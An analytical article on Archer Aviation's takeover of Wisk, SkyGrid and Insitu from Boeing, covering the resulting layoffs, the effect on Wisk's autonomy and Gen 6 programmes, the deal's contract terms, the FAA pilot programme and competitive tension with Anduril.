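When Archer announced the closing on 2 December, it planned to put Wisk and SkyGrid into its air taxi and AI unit immediately and leave Insitu more independent. It also planned to combine overlapping functions to bring operating expenses into line with its targets, but it did not say whether that would mean job cuts, AIN reported. Gupta, who had been acting chief financial officer since September 2024, took the job permanently.

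On 3 December, Archer told the affected staff about the job cuts, and it filed a notice on 4 December, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Archer Aviation Is Laying Off 20% of Its Workforce*. The cuts amount to about 20% of the four companies' combined staff. Archer expects to spend $20 million to $30 million on them, almost all in cash, and to save $150 million to $190 million a year in pay and benefits. It plans to finish the cuts in the first quarter of 2027, when the required notice periods end.

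Wisk lost by far the most staff. In *Archer Aviation Layoffs Decimate Wisk Aero*, Daleo (2026) reports that three laid-off employees, who asked not to be named, put the cuts at around 80% of Wisk's staff. Two of them said that nearly the whole battery team had gone. Archer's chief strategy officer, Eric Lentell, described the cuts more mildly to Head (2026), in *Archer spares Insitu, trims Wisk workforce to manage cash burn*. He said that most of the jobs were in the US and involved overlap between the air taxi work at Archer and at Wisk, including SkyGrid, and that Insitu was largely spared.

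Both accounts can be true. Archer did not disclose how many people it was laying off, but the savings allow a rough estimate. Assuming each job costs $250,000 a year, the savings equal 600 to 760 jobs. If all of those jobs were at Wisk and made up 80% of its staff, Wisk had 750 to 950 employees before the cuts and has 150 to 190 now. Wisk would have fewer employees left if some of the cuts fell on Archer's own staff. Former employees may not know the exact total, but their figure is believable.

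The loss of the battery team suggests that Archer is cutting jobs that duplicate its own. Archer already makes batteries and electric engines for Midnight, so it has little use for a second team to design them. It has no equivalent of Wisk's work on radar, detect and avoid, or flight without GPS. Keeping mostly autonomy engineers would fit Goldstein's plan to use Wisk for Halo. If Archer cut those engineers as deeply as the battery team, it will struggle to get the "fraction of the time" saving he promised.

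Gen 6 is much harder to fit in, because a company that had lost most of its staff and nearly all its battery engineers could not develop and certify a new passenger aircraft at anything like its former pace. Passenger service by 2030 was already unlikely and now looks unachievable unless Archer hires a new team. The cuts also weaken Yutko's argument in August that the sale would help Wisk develop its products and reach the market faster, at least for Gen 6, which Wisk had spent 16 years working towards.

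The departures also make Archer more dependent on the software records questioned in O'Neill's lawsuit, because fewer of the developers remain to explain their work.

The savings will mainly stop Archer's losses from growing, because Boeing was paying Wisk's staff until 1 December and most of the costs being cut were never in Archer's results. Ehsan points out that a full year of savings would cover only about one quarter's loss, which was $178.5 million in the third quarter on Archer's adjusted EBITDA measure. That comparison still overstates how much the savings help. Even the reduced Wisk would cost about $38 million to $48 million a year in pay on the same assumptions, as much as Insitu might earn at a very good profit margin.

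The second quarter of 2027 will be the first to show the full effect of the cuts. Ehsan suggests judging them by whether Archer's fourth-quarter loss is well below the third quarter's, which is too early because many of the affected staff will still be on the payroll in December.

Keeping Insitu separate is sensible. Insitu makes money, is in Washington state, and has military customers who care about steady deliveries, so Archer has more to lose than to gain by reorganising it. But Insitu contributes less to a single platform the more independently it runs. Archer has also cut an unknown number of jobs at SkyGrid, whose software was the most promising to pair with ZEE.

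### Former staff and Boeing's temporary services

Boeing has promised not to solicit employees of the three businesses for three years after the closing. Sellers often agree to this because they know who the best employees are and could otherwise hire them back after the sale. Archer said in August that the promise covers "any continuing employee", with customary exceptions.

It probably does little to stop Boeing from hiring people Archer has laid off. Boeing could hire several hundred experienced engineers who already know the technology it has a licence to use. It may not want that many, since it has just stopped paying for them, but even a small group could help it adapt Wisk's autonomy to its own aircraft. Boeing would then still have the technology and some of the people who understand it best, even though Archer had paid for the business.

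Other companies can hire them too. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so a Wisk engineer can move straight to Joby. Former staff still may not take files or reveal trade secrets. Wisk once accused an engineer of doing so for Archer's benefit, and Archer now has to protect the same secrets.

Archer and Boeing have also promised to protect each other's confidential information. The agreement ends after three years, or sooner if both companies choose, but trade secrets remain protected indefinitely.

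Boeing will keep supplying some operational services to the three businesses for a limited period, at cost and in much the same way as before, and they will supply a smaller set to Boeing. Archer did not list the services in August, but such agreements typically cover payroll, computer systems and purchasing. Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advised Archer, describes the sale as a complex "carve-out" across several countries, including the US, Australia and the UAE. A carve-out separates a business from a parent whose systems it shares, so moving everything at once would risk late wages or missing parts.

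The arrangement allows more time, but it also delays any rise in Insitu's costs from leaving Boeing, so Insitu's first results under Archer may look better than later ones.

### The federal pilot programme

In March 2026, the Department of Transportation and the FAA chose eight projects for the federal pilot programme, officially the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP). Archer is part of three, led by the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey and the transport departments of Texas and Florida, and Wisk leads a fourth. Archer therefore nominally has a role in half of the projects.

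AIN wrote in August that the future of Wisk's project was unclear. The job cuts add to the doubt, since Wisk would need people to prepare the aircraft, supervise flights and work with the FAA. The landing tests planned at Hollister until early 2028 are in doubt for the same reason.

Archer could continue the project on a smaller scale, for example by flying Wisk's equipment on a helicopter or on Midnight with a pilot on board. It would probably need the government's agreement to change the aircraft. Dropping the project would save money, but Archer would lose a chance to gather evidence about pilotless flight and to build a working relationship with the officials who will decide on it. Archer's other three projects can't replace this one because they are about Midnight, which has a pilot.

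### Insitu and Anduril

Anduril, already Archer's partner and customer, is now a competitor too, because it sells surveillance drones of its own.

Halo and Thunder cause little friction because they are far larger than anything Insitu makes. Omen is more likely to cause trouble. It takes off vertically and needs no runway, so a navy looking for a long-endurance drone might compare it with Insitu's Integrator. Anduril is developing Omen with EDGE, an Emirati defence group, and Boeing Emirates sells and supports Insitu's drones in the UAE. If the two drones competed for an order, Archer would earn something either way, as a parts supplier to Anduril or as the owner of Insitu. But Anduril would know that Archer would earn much more if Insitu won.

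Anduril might respond by finding another supplier for Omen or telling Archer less about its plans. Insitu's independence helps reduce this risk, because Archer can prevent Insitu's sales staff from seeing what Archer's powertrain engineers learn about Omen.

Boeing's role makes this harder. Anduril competes with Boeing for military aircraft contracts, and a Boeing executive now sits on the board of Archer, which is helping to build Thunder. Yutko can stay out of discussions about Thunder, but the cross-licence might be a bigger worry. If it covers improvements to Wisk's software, Archer's work on Thunder could end up in Boeing's aircraft. Anduril would then have good reason to keep its software separate, and Wisk would contribute less to Thunder than Archer has suggested.

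### Archer's earlier purchases

Archer acquired patents and manufacturing know-how from Overair and Lilium, neither of which was still a serious competitor, but it did not take on a business with hundreds of engineers. Owning patents doesn't involve managing staff or keeping customers, so these purchases are evidence that Archer can identify useful technology at a struggling rival, but not that it can merge with a working company. The benefit of the technology is also unproven, because much of it was meant for an aircraft that Archer has not yet flown.

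Hawthorne Airport is a better precedent for one purchase helping several parts of the company. After taking over the lease, Archer bought the airport's fixed-base operator, the business that fuels, parks and services visiting aircraft. The airport already brings in revenue, and it gives Archer a test site for ZEE and a base for Midnight's planned flights in Los Angeles.

But a small airport is much simpler to run than Insitu, and Hawthorne did not duplicate anything Archer already had. Much of Wisk overlapped with Archer, which has so far handled that purchase more like its purchases from Overair and Lilium, keeping the technology but not most of the company that developed it.
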